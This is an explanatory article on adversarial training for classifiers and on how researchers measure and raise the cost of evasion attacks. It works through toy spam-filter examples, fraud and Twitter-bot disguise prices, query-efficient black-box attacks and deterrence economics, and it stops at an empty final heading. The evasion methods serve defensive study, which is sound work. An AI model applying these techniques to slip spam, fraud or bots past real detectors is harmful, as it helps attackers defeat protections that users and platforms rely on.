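# Training classifiers on low-cost adversarial examples to raise the cost of attacks

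## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and two meanings of "cheap"

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or malicious and harmless software. People who would profit from a wrong answer can often get one by altering the input. An input deliberately altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer is called an adversarial example. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first research on such attacks to 2004, when the targets were spam filters. About a decade later, researchers found that changes too small to see could make neural networks mislabel photographs. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the examples the classifier learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards agency NIST, lists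 it as one of three kinds of defence that have held up reasonably well.

Adversarial training is also slow. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, estimate that it takes on average eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training, because the defender has to keep attacking the model while training it. This is why there is interest in adversarial examples that take less work to make.

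### A spam filter with two features

Suppose a spam filter uses only two features of a message: *b*, the number of words typical of spam, and *g*, the number of words typical of ordinary mail. It computes a score, *z* = 2*b* − *g* − 3, and marks the message as spam if *z* is above zero. The numbers 2, −1 and −3 are the filter's parameters. Training sets them using a loss, which measures how wrong the filter is on a given message. A common loss is based on the probability of spam, calculated from the score as *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For a spam message, the loss is −ln *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and rises as *p* falls.

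The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss changes as each number that feeds into it changes. Training takes the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves each parameter a little to lower the loss. An attacker holds the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and adjusts the input to raise the loss (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*).

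A message with four spam words and two ordinary ones scores 3, and the filter catches it with a loss of about 0.05. Biggio and Roli describe two old tricks the spammer can use. One is to misspell a spam word, so that a person can still read it but the filter no longer counts it. The other is to add an ordinary word. The gradient shows that misspelling is twice as effective, since each misspelled word lowers the score by 2 and each added word by 1. Two misspellings bring the score to −1, so the message goes through and the loss rises to about 1.31.

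An attack's perturbation budget is the largest change it may make. No single edit gets this message past the filter, but misspelling does with a budget of two edits. The budget is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. This spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail (and has no interest in getting legitimate mail marked as spam), knows the filter's parameters, and can misspell or add up to two words. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. They advise assuming that the attacker understands the defence completely, even if the model's owner would prefer to keep it secret.

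In image recognition the budget is usually a distance. The attacker may change every pixel, but each by at most a small amount ε. This limit is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object that many real attackers don't need to go unnoticed. Some only need to preserve the content, such as a pirated film that must stay watchable. Malware has to keep working, but its code can change in any way that allows this, and some attackers can submit anything. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) raise a related problem in fraud detection. If a detector looks at a transaction's amount and the device that sent it, there is no sensible way to measure the distance between an Android phone and an iPhone.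 Switching from one to the other still costs the fraudster something, so the paper defines the budget as a cost.

### The objective of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on inputs as they come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as a minimum over a maximum:

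$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, *x* is an input and *y* is its correct label, with both drawn from the data *D*. *L* is the loss, δ is a change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that increases the current model's loss the most. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed input. Training alternates between these two steps on each batch.

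In the spam filter, with a limit of two edits, the inner step returns the message with two words misspelled, so its counts are now *b* = 2 and *g* = 2. The outer step treats it like any other training message labeled "spam". One gradient step of size 0.2 moves the parameters from 2, −1 and −3 to roughly 2.29, −0.71 and −2.85. The altered message now scores about 0.3, so the filter catches it, and the spammer needs a third edit to get through. However, an honest message with two spam words and two ordinary ones, which used to pass, now also goes to the junk folder, because a filter that uses only those two counts can't distinguish it from the disguised spam. In real training, the honest messages in the batch partly offset this change. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

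Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies treating the altered message as ordinary training data. It states that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the input where the maximum occurs. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not meet those conditions exactly, but compute the gradient this way anyway.

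If the maximum loss over all allowed changes to an input is small, then no allowed change fools the classifier, whatever search method the attacker uses. This guarantee is what makes the min-max form attractive. But defenders usually can't compute the maximum exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it with either a single gradient step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or many small steps that stay within the budget (projected gradient descent, PGD). Because the approximation can fall below the true maximum, a model may reach a low loss on every adversarial example it meets in training while the search misses worse ones that are also allowed. The less computation the defender uses for this search, the more likely it is to miss them.

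### Retraining once, and random changes

The inner step has to attack the current model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, describes continually updating the adversarial examples as the parameters change. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish this from adversarial retraining, in which the defender attacks a finished model once, adds the results to the training data and trains again. Retraining is simpler, and it also suits older kinds of classifier that do not learn by gradient steps. Its weakness is that the fixed examples target the old model's faults, and the retrained model may have different ones. A spam filter retrained on misspelled messages might come to rely more on the count of ordinary words, which would make padding a message with such words an easier way to evade it. Continuous training would produce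 padded messages as soon as padding became the best attack. Adversarial fine-tuning is a compromise that uses ordinary training for most of the run and only adversarial examples in the final stretch.

Random data augmentation also trains on altered inputs, such as shifted pictures or pictures with added noise, but its objective replaces the maximum with an average over random changes. This makes a large difference in high dimensions. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs, each with a weight of size *m*, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by ε*mn*. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so their average effect is zero and their typical effect is about ε*m*√*n*. With 10,000 pixels, the attacker's shifts move the score about a hundred times as far as random ones typically do. Goodfellow and colleagues accordingly describe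 adversarial training as a search among all the noisy versions of an input for the few that are hard to classify.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack fools the classifier. The two don't always add up to 100%, because they can have different denominators. If a classifier gets 90% of unaltered inputs right, and an attack tried only on those succeeds 40% of the time, robust accuracy over all inputs is 54%. Carlini and colleagues point out that papers differ on whether an input must be correctly classified before it is altered for the altered version to count as an adversarial example, so figures from different papers may not be comparable even when they have the same name.

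Neither figure can be interpreted without knowing the budget. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when the budget is zero, and every classifier fails when the budget is large enough. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a curve of attack success rate against budget, extended until the attack always succeeds. Biggio and Roli draw similar curves for two hypothetical classifiers, and the one that is more accurate without an attack performs worse under a strong attack.

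Measured robustness depends on the attack as well as the budget. Against the original spam filter, two edits spent on adding good words leave the message with a score of 1, so it is still caught, while two edits spent on misspelling get it through. A tester who tried only adding words would report perfect robust accuracy on that message, even though misspelling reduces it to zero. Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the best attack within the budget. The bound can be very loose when the tester reuses the attack from training. Carlini and colleagues warn against this because the model may have overfitted to that attack, and they recommend adaptive attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks to AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, similarly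 argues that a test with one fixed perturbation cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying.

### Cheap to generate and cheap to mount

Researchers call adversarial examples "cheap" in two senses. The first concerns the defender's generation cost, which is what it takes to produce one adversarial example for training. The second concerns the attacker, who has to find a change that works, which takes queries, computation, skill or time, and then make that change, which may mean buying a phone or rewriting a program.

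In malware detection, some adversarial examples are quick to generate but of no direct use to an attacker. A detector often works from a feature vector, a list of numbers computed from the program file. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that PGD alters such a vector in about two thousandths of a second, but the result may not match any working program. An attack called AIMED edits the program file itself to produce realistic examples, ones that correspond to a working program, but it takes about 45 seconds for each, more than 20,000 times as long. A defender can fill a training set with PGD's vectors overnight, but an attacker who has one of them still has to build a program that matches it.

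Piracy is an example of the reverse. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter by re-filming a television screen. Viewers can see that the match was re-filmed and do not mind. The pirate needs a camera and a tripod, but no gradient and hardly any search. One such recording would cost the defender about as much as it costs the pirate, who needs only one. The defender needs thousands, across different screens, angles and lighting, or a simulation good enough to replace them.

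Some adversarial examples are cheap in both senses. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers facing a commercial phishing-page detector relied on cropping, masking and blurring images. A defender can produce millions of examples the same way.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defence adds no robustness if it only makes the search for an adversarial example take ten seconds instead of one. They are right if robustness means that no adversarial example exists within the budget, and ten seconds of computing would deter almost nobody. A defence that raised the search from ten queries to ten thousand might still be worth having on a service that closes suspicious accounts, but the defender should describe it as making attacks harder rather than as making the classifier robust.

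Taken strictly, the min-max objective guarantees protection only against the changes in *S*, and only as far as the inner step has searched them. It guarantees nothing against an attacker who searches longer, changes more, or makes a change the defender did not think of. However, the classifier uses the same parameters for all inputs, so adjusting them for one attack can also affect others. In the spam filter, the single update against misspelling raised the number of good words that a spammer using only padding must add from three to seven, although no padded message had appeared in training. This toy model has only three parameters, so it cannot settle how far training real classifiers on cheap examples also makes expensive attacks harder.

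## How the cost of an attack is measured

A defender who claims that hardening has made a classifier more costly to attack needs a way to measure that cost. Researchers have used the size of the change to the input, a weighted cost of that change, the number of queries, computation, money and people's time. Some of these measure how hard it is to find a change that works, and others measure how much it costs to carry the change out.

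### Cost to find and cost to enact

The cost to find an adversarial example is what the attacker spends searching for it. The cost to enact it is what the attacker spends carrying out the change, such as on an older account or a new domain. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a spammer who opens a webmail account and sends trial messages to see which ones the filter blocks. The trials are the cost to find, and the cost to enact is how much less effective the message becomes as an advertisement when the spammer rewords it.

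An attacker often pays for a search only once, because the results can be reused, but has to pay for many changes again in every attack. If the search costs *F* and each altered message costs *v*, then each of *n* messages costs *F*/*n* + *v*. If *F* is $500 and *v* is 10 cents, a spammer who sends 10,000 messages pays 15 cents for each. A defence that makes the search ten times as expensive raises this to 60 cents, and one that adds a dollar to the cost of each altered message raises it to $1.15. For a fraudster who makes only ten attempts, the first defence raises the cost of each attempt from $50.10 to $500.10, and the second raises it only to $51.10.

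### Pricing each change

The earliest work, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), assigns a cost *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′) to changing feature *i* from *x*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ′, and adds these costs up over all the features. In its model, the attacker looks for the lowest-cost change that gets a message past the filter, and leaves the message alone if that cost exceeds the value of getting through.

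One experiment used 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list and a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from individual words. Getting a message through was worth 20 units to the attacker, which set the spending limit per message in every setting. With no attack, the filter missed 94 messages. It missed all 481 when the attacker could add words at one unit each, 477 when added text cost a tenth of a unit per character, and 408 when the attacker could only swap words for synonyms at one unit each. The first two settings differed only in what an added word cost. The synonym setting also used a different version of the filter, one that counts how often each word occurs, so the lower figure may reflect the filter as well as the narrower choice of changes. The attacker knows the filter completely, so the search takes only computation, about half a second per message in the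 slowest setting.

Attackers rarely know a filter that well. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed one who can only submit messages and see whether the filter blocks them. They also defined the minimal adversarial cost, which is the least an attacker must spend to get a given input misclassified. For a spam message *x* and a filter *f*, it is

$$\mathrm{MAC}(x)=\min_{x'\,:\,f(x')=\text{legitimate}} c(x,x')$$

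where *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of sending *x*′ in place of *x*. Lowd and Meek multiplied the change in each feature by a price for that feature and added up the results. Deleting the name of the product, for instance, probably hurts a spammer more than deleting most other words.

Giving edits different costs can change which attack is cheapest. The two-feature spam filter described earlier lets a message with a score of 3 through after two misspellings or three added words, so misspelling costs less if every edit counts the same. But if each misspelling costs 3 units, because it puts readers off, and each added word costs half a unit, misspelling costs 6 units and adding words costs 1.5. This formula still assigns the same cost to raising a feature as to lowering it. Kireev and colleagues let the two costs differ, which matters when an attacker can buy more of something but can't take it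 away.

Lowd and Meek then asked how many queries it takes to reach the minimal cost. They call a family of classifiers learnable if an attacker has a procedure that always reaches the minimum, or gets within a fixed factor of it, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the classifier's description. Linear filters, which add up weighted features, are learnable. When the features record only whether each word is present, and every change costs the same, the attacker can always find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum. The procedure starts from a legitimate message that the filter accepts and moves it back towards the spam one word at a time, keeping each step that still passes and replacing two changes with one where possible. The attacker finds a low-cost disguise but learns only part of how the filter works. Working out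 which words can affect the verdict at all is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against a naive Bayes filter, an attacker with a dictionary of 23,000 words changed a median of 23 words, after about 261,000 queries. An attacker who used only the 1,000 most common words changed 34, but needed only about 25,000 queries. The shorter list cut the cost to find by about nine tenths and raised the cost to enact by about half. A spammer who plans to send the message to millions of people might prefer the longer search, provided the filter stays the same. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns would still work against a filter that its owner retrains often. If it would not, the attacker would have to keep repeating the search.

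### Why distances replaced costs

According to Kireev and colleagues, the field largely stopped measuring attacks by price after researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes can fool image classifiers. It instead measured the size of the change with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one.

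Measuring cost by distance made sense for images. Every feature is the colour of a pixel, so there is little reason to assign a higher cost to changing one than another, and researchers can compare results without first agreeing on the cost of each change. Distances also suit fast attacks. PGD can take a gradient step and then move back to the nearest point within the allowed distance, whereas the search that Kireev and colleagues use for changes with assigned costs runs the model thousands of times.

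Researchers then also measured attacks by distance in problems where distance has little to do with the resources an attacker needs. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems or other domains, and attackers have methods besides adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues object to a different assumption, that attackers compute gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group worked with people in industry and could not identify a real attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons to expect the same of attacks on network intrusion detection systems: outsiders can't see the model's gradients, the operators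 don't intend outsiders to query the model, and the features constrain one another. Simple changes made blindly are more practical against these systems.

This is an absence of evidence, and people who evade detectors successfully have little reason to publish how. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the running time of a gradient attack as a real attacker's cost to find. We can infer much less from it about the cost to enact, because if changing two words gets a message past the filter, a spammer can find those two words by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly assumes that attackers without gradients would run much the same search but pick candidate changes at random.

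### Queries, computation and people's time

For an attacker who sees only verdicts, the obvious measure of search is the number of queries. The first attack of this kind on image classifiers needed more than 100,000, and later ones cut that by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total is the wrong thing to minimize. On a platform that screens uploads, an ordinary picture costs the attacker almost nothing, but a picture that the classifier flags may cost the whole account. They write the cost as

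$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where *Q*_total counts all queries, *Q*_flagged counts those that the classifier flags, *c*₀ is the small price of any query and *c*_flagged is the extra price of a flagged one. In their tests on an image classifier, about half or more of the queries in every existing attack drew a flag. The attack with the fewest queries made 328, of which 244 drew one.

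An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Suppose a step of the attack must find how far a harmless picture can move towards the forbidden one before the classifier flags it, and there are 1,000 possible positions. Repeatedly halving the range takes ten queries and draws about five flags. Moving one position at a time from the harmless end takes about 500 queries on average but draws only one flag. If each query costs 1 and each flag adds 10, halving costs 60 and moving one position at a time costs 510. If each flag adds 1,000, the costs are 5,010 and 1,500.

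Debenedetti and colleagues built stealthier attacks that make more unflagged queries in order to make fewer flagged ones. The most extreme attack reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged queries by 350 to 1,400, so it lowers the total cost only if a flagged query costs about a thousand times as much as an unflagged one. They recommend reporting both counts so that readers can calculate the total cost using their own prices for each type of query.

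*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes earlier stealthy attacks for giving no weight to unflagged queries, which led them to make millions of these for every hundred flagged ones. Its own attacks work with any relative weighting of flagged and unflagged queries.

When an attacker has a copy of the model, the effort of an attack is measured in computation instead. The 2025 study of the production malware detector measured how more computation affects the success rate. Its attack uses the gradient to pick promising changes, tries a number of them at each step and keeps the best. Trying more of them raised the success rate, but beyond a certain point the gains were small. Where the gains are small, a defence that doubles the computation an attack needs will hardly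 reduce its success. Computation is easy to measure, and the measurement is easy to repeat, but it leaves out how the attacker got the model and who wrote the attack.

Human time includes that work, and it is the natural measure when people craft attacks by hand, as in experiments that time them. But it varies with skill and practice, and a tool that took one person hours to develop can save others that time once it is shared.

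### Dollar prices for a Twitter bot

In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) calculated the minimal adversarial cost for a detector of Twitter bots. They represented the attacker's options as a graph in which each node is a possible version of the account and each edge is a single change with its own cost. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest total cost of any path from the bot's account to a version that the detector classifies as human.

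Their detector classified 88% of accounts correctly. They first counted every change equally. A change meant moving a feature, such as the number of replies, up or down by one of 20 bands, or adding or dropping an app used for posting. For the 41 test accounts that the detector had marked as bots, the fewest changes needed to pass as human averaged 2.2. The average was 3.9 if the attacker wanted the detector to be at least 75% confident that the account was human.

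The extra changes can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Adversarial examples that only just crossed the detector's threshold also fooled four other models in 38% to 74% of cases, while high-confidence examples did so in 84% to 100%. An attacker could therefore develop examples against their own detector and rarely query the real one. However, the four models were trained on the same data as the original, which a real attacker may not have.

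Kulynych and colleagues then used market prices. Online services charged about $2 to write a tweet or a reply and 2.5 cents for a like or a retweet, and the attacker could only add these. These purchases alone were enough for 70% of the bots to pass as human, at prices from 2 cents to $281.60, with an average of $35.70. These figures are on the low side because they assume the smallest purchase that moves a feature into the next band. They also cover only the cost of carrying out the attack, because the calculation assumes the attacker already knows all the detector's parameters.

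Measuring cost in money makes it possible to compare different kinds of changes. For a detector of payment fraud, Kireev and colleagues assumed that disguising the type of device costs 10 cents, registering a new email address 20 cents, and obtaining another kind of payment card about $20 on darknet markets. Counting changed features would weight all three equally. The card price comes from a market and the other two are guesses, but the defender doesn't need exact figures, because a system that withstands an attacker who pays the assumed prices also withstands anyone who has to pay more for the same changes.

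### Upper and lower bounds

The cost of a successful attack is an upper bound on the minimal adversarial cost. When an attack fails, the search may have missed a low-cost change that works, so the failure proves very little. To show that no low-cost attack exists, the defender needs a lower bound that covers every possible change, including those nobody has tried.

The two-feature spam filter is simple enough to have both an upper and a lower bound on the minimum number of edits. A spammer who only adds words gets the message through with three edits, so the minimum is at most three. The score has to fall by 3 and no single edit lowers it by more than 2, so one edit is never enough. Two misspellings do work, so the minimum is exactly two. A lower-bound argument like this one, which rules out all changes with fewer edits at once, is called a certificate.

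Upper bounds from attacks can be far too high. On the Twitter bots, Kulynych and colleagues found that random search returned disguises costing up to 11 times the minimum. Kireev and colleagues compared an exact search with a greedy attack, which always takes the step with the best return for its cost. The median greedy attack cost no more than the minimum and the average was 1.8 times as high, but a few cost more than 100 times the minimum. A defender relying on the greedy attack would greatly overestimate the cost of attacking those few inputs.

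Exact search removes this error by examining changes in order of price. The first one that works is the cheapest, and a tester who stops early has still ruled out every attack below the price reached. Kulynych and colleagues sped up the search with an algorithm called A\*, which finds the minimum as long as its estimate of the remaining cost is never too high. Multiplying this estimate by five made the search about a thousand times faster and guaranteed a result within five times the minimum. If this faster search returns a $50 attack, the minimum lies between $10 and $50.

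The estimates have to come from certificates. Linear models have a simple formula, but the calculation is much slower for neural networks, and the methods available in 2018 handled only distance norms. Certificates can also be too cautious, because a standard one covers all numerical changes, including those that match no real account. For the Twitter bots, the true minimum was up to 26 times as high as the certificate's estimate.

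Nelson and colleagues note that lower bounds on the minimal adversarial cost are typically harder to obtain than upper bounds. They also want lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs, which would be strong evidence of security. Such a bound would hold only for the kind of feedback it assumes the attacker gets. For example, if a linear classifier with *D* features returns its score instead of a yes or no, an attacker can work out all its parameters with *D* + 1 queries.

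### Summarizing the costs of many attacks

Even when a tester knows the minimal cost for every input, which model looks stronger can depend on how those costs are summarized. Suppose two fraud detectors face the same five fraudulent transactions, and the attacker always finds the cheapest disguise. The costs in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal cost for each of the five inputs | $4, $8, $10, $60, $90 | $12, $16, $18, $20, $24 |
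| Attack success rate at a budget of $5 | 20% | 0% |
| Attack success rate at a budget of $25 | 60% | 100% |
| Median minimal cost | $10 | $18 |
| Mean cost of successful attacks, budget $25 | $7.33 | $18 |
| Mean cost of successful attacks, budget $100 | $34.40 | $18 |

At a budget of $25, model A is stronger by success rate, but model B is stronger by the median and the mean. At a budget of $5, B is stronger by success rate, and at $100, A is stronger by the mean.

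The mean cost of successful attacks is the most misleading of these figures, because hardening a model can lower it. If the defender retrains model A so that the $8 and $10 attacks cost $40 each, only the $4 attack still succeeds within $25. The mean drops from $7.33 to $4, although no attack has become cheaper.

The Twitter results provide a real example: when Kulynych and colleagues required 75% confidence, the share of bots that could pass by buying tweets and likes fell from 70% to 19%, and the highest price among them fell from $281.60 to $218.20. The stricter requirement can't make any account cheaper to disguise, so the $281.60 account must no longer have been able to pass, which removed it from the calculation. Lowd and Meek's medians similarly leave out the 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict.

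A median over all inputs avoids this problem if the tester assigns an infinite cost to inputs with no possible attack. By that rule, the median cost for bots in the high-confidence test is infinite. But the median hides the cheapest cases, and an attacker who can choose which transaction to disguise will pay $4 against model A and $12 against model B. A curve of success rate against budget shows all of this, including where the ranking of the two models reverses.

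## When a higher attack cost deters an attacker

Hardening a classifier against cheap attacks leaves the expensive ones working. It can still prevent harm if the expensive attacks cost more than they are worth to the people who would carry them out. That argument has five premises:

1. Many attackers stop when an attack costs more than it brings in.
2. Hardening removes the cheapest attacks.
3. The attackers have no substitute that is about as cheap.
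4. The higher cost lasts.
5. The defence costs less than the harm it prevents.

All five have to hold for the same classifier and the same attackers, and each fails in some realistic cases.

### Gain minus cost

Kireev and colleagues define an attacker's utility as the gain from a successful attack minus its cost:

$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x,x')$$

The attacker gains *g*(*x*′) if the altered input *x*′ evades the classifier, and the alteration costs *c*(*x*, *x*′). The attacker goes ahead only if the utility, *g*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′), is at least τ, the smallest profit they will accept. If the alteration doesn't affect the gain, each input has its own cost budget, *g* − τ.

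Suppose it costs $50 to disguise a fraudulent card payment, and hardening the classifier raises this to $250. A fraudster who expects to gain $200 used to make $150 and would now lose $50. One who expects to gain $2,000 still makes $1,750. If the two kinds of fraud are equally common, hardening stops half of the frauds but saves only an eleventh of the money. If there are a hundred small frauds for every large one, it saves about 91% of the money.

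Kireev and colleagues measured the profit from attacking undefended models. The average successful attack on a payment-fraud detector made between about $10 and $125, depending on the type of model. On a model that screens applicants for home loans, it made between $400,000 and $600,000. An extra cost of $200 per attack would make the average payment attack unprofitable but barely reduce the profit from a loan attack.

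Some attackers are not after money. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. Kireev and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that utility can include any concern the attacker can express in the same units, such as the risk of detection, which reduces the expected gain. The formula then still applies, but it doesn't help the defender much, because outsiders can't tell what a government would pay to disable a power grid. The premise that higher costs deter attackers is much safer for spam and fraud, which people carry out in bulk for profit.

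The defender has to estimate the attacker's finances, and can safely underestimate prices but not the attacker's budget. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, an attacker willing to spend far more than the defender had assumed still made a high profit.

### The cheapest attack that still works

Hardening raises the minimal adversarial cost only as far as the next cheapest attack. In the payment example from the previous section, disguising the device costs 10 cents, a new email address 20 cents and a different kind of card about $20. Suppose any one of these would get a fraudulent payment through. If hardening removes only the device trick, the cost of the attack rises from 10 cents to 20, which is too small an increase to deter a fraudster. If hardening also removes the email trick, the cost rises to about $20. The device trick fails in both cases, so a defender who reports only that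 it no longer works hasn't shown whether an attack now costs 20 cents or $20.

Hardening usually makes an attack fail more often rather than removing it. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average, so cutting the success rate from 80% to 40% doubles the cost of a success. But this assumes the attacker has to pay for an attempt before learning whether it works. Kireev and colleagues model an attacker who can query the detector first and discard the disguises that fail. That attacker uses only some queries on the failures, and the disguises that still work cost the same to use as before.

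Attackers can also switch to methods that avoid the classifier altogether. ITPro reports that 88% of the NCSC's recorded incidents at large organizations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services. A better phishing filter won't stop an attacker who already has a working password.

When a hardened filter makes phishing more expensive, an attacker may buy a stolen password instead. If the password costs more than the phishing message did before, hardening the filter has still raised the attacker's costs, though by less than a test of the filter alone would suggest. Fraudsters may also move to a bank with a weaker detector, which helps the bank that hardened its own but may not reduce fraud overall.

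### Attacks that many people can reuse

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) divides an attacker's costs into initial and ongoing costs. Initial costs include studying the target, training a substitute model to practise on, and hiring skilled people. Ongoing costs, such as computation or a query fee, recur with every altered input. If the initial cost is *I* and each altered input brings an expected profit of *e* after its ongoing cost, then the expected net profit from *N* inputs is *Ne* − *I*, and the attack breaks even at *N* = *I*/*e*.

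Suppose a team spends $50,000 finding a disguise that works on many payments. Each use costs $5 and brings in $30, so the team breaks even after 2,000 uses. If hardening makes the search ten times as expensive, the team needs 20,000 uses to break even, which a large operation might well manage. If hardening instead raises the cost of each use from $5 to $31, the team loses $1 per use and can never break even.

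The search cost also stops mattering once someone has paid it. In the model of Samsinger and colleagues, the attacker pays the initial cost whether or not an attack follows, so it doesn't affect the decision to attack. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it accurately describes someone who already has a working tool, whether they built it or got it from someone else. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, several AI hacking frameworks that criminals now use began as legitimate tools for testing network security. The criminals pay to run them but did not pay to develop them. These tools break into networks rather than fool classifiers, but attackers using a shared method of evading a classifier would also avoid the development cost.

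Attackers can sometimes reuse a disguise. If one $250 disguise lasts for ten payments of $200, the fraudster makes a profit of $1,750, the same as from a single $2,000 fraud. In that case, hardening deters the small frauds only if the bank also closes the account after the first payment.

Defenders may be able to counter shared attacks by limiting how often each one works. A disguise that breaks even after 2,000 uses is a bad investment if the defender usually notices and retrains after 1,000. This requires quick retraining, which low-cost training examples make easier.

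### Falling prices

A deterrent that relies on the cost of searching weakens as searching gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls by 4.7-fold a year.

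Suppose hardening raises the cost of a search from $100 to $1,000, the search consists entirely of running an AI model, and a success is worth $200. If the cost of running the model falls 13-fold in a year, the search then costs $77, which is less than before the hardening, and the attack is profitable again. If it falls 4.7-fold, the search costs about $213, which is just enough to keep the attack unprofitable. Estimates of the decline vary a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice, and nobody has measured a comparable series for the cost of evading classifiers.

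Defenders can't count on AI companies to keep prices high or refuse service to attackers, because attackers can run open models themselves. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models.

There is already evidence of how cheaper searching affects security in general. In November 2026, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported that the NCSC was seeing a marked increase in fast, low-cost attacks of this kind across many sectors. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency attributes the lower costs largely to the hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The weaknesses they exploited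 were not new. Many organizations had tolerated them for years, protected in part because looking for them took too much of a person's time. The organizations lost that protection even though their own systems had not changed.

Martin notes that the frameworks make a lot of noise and are easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. The NCSC's advice, as Infosecurity Magazine summarizes it, includes limiting the rate of requests, restricting sign-ups that use disposable email addresses, and planting decoys that use up an AI agent's time and attempts. These measures add a cost to each attempt that doesn't depend only on the price of computation. Hardening can have a similar effect if it forces the attacker to give something up or to buy something, such as a stolen payment card, that doesn't become 13 times cheaper when language models do.

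The defender's computation also gets cheaper, so the defender can repeat the hardening more often. However, cheaper computation does not reduce the accuracy loss that hardening causes on unaltered inputs.

### When not defending is better

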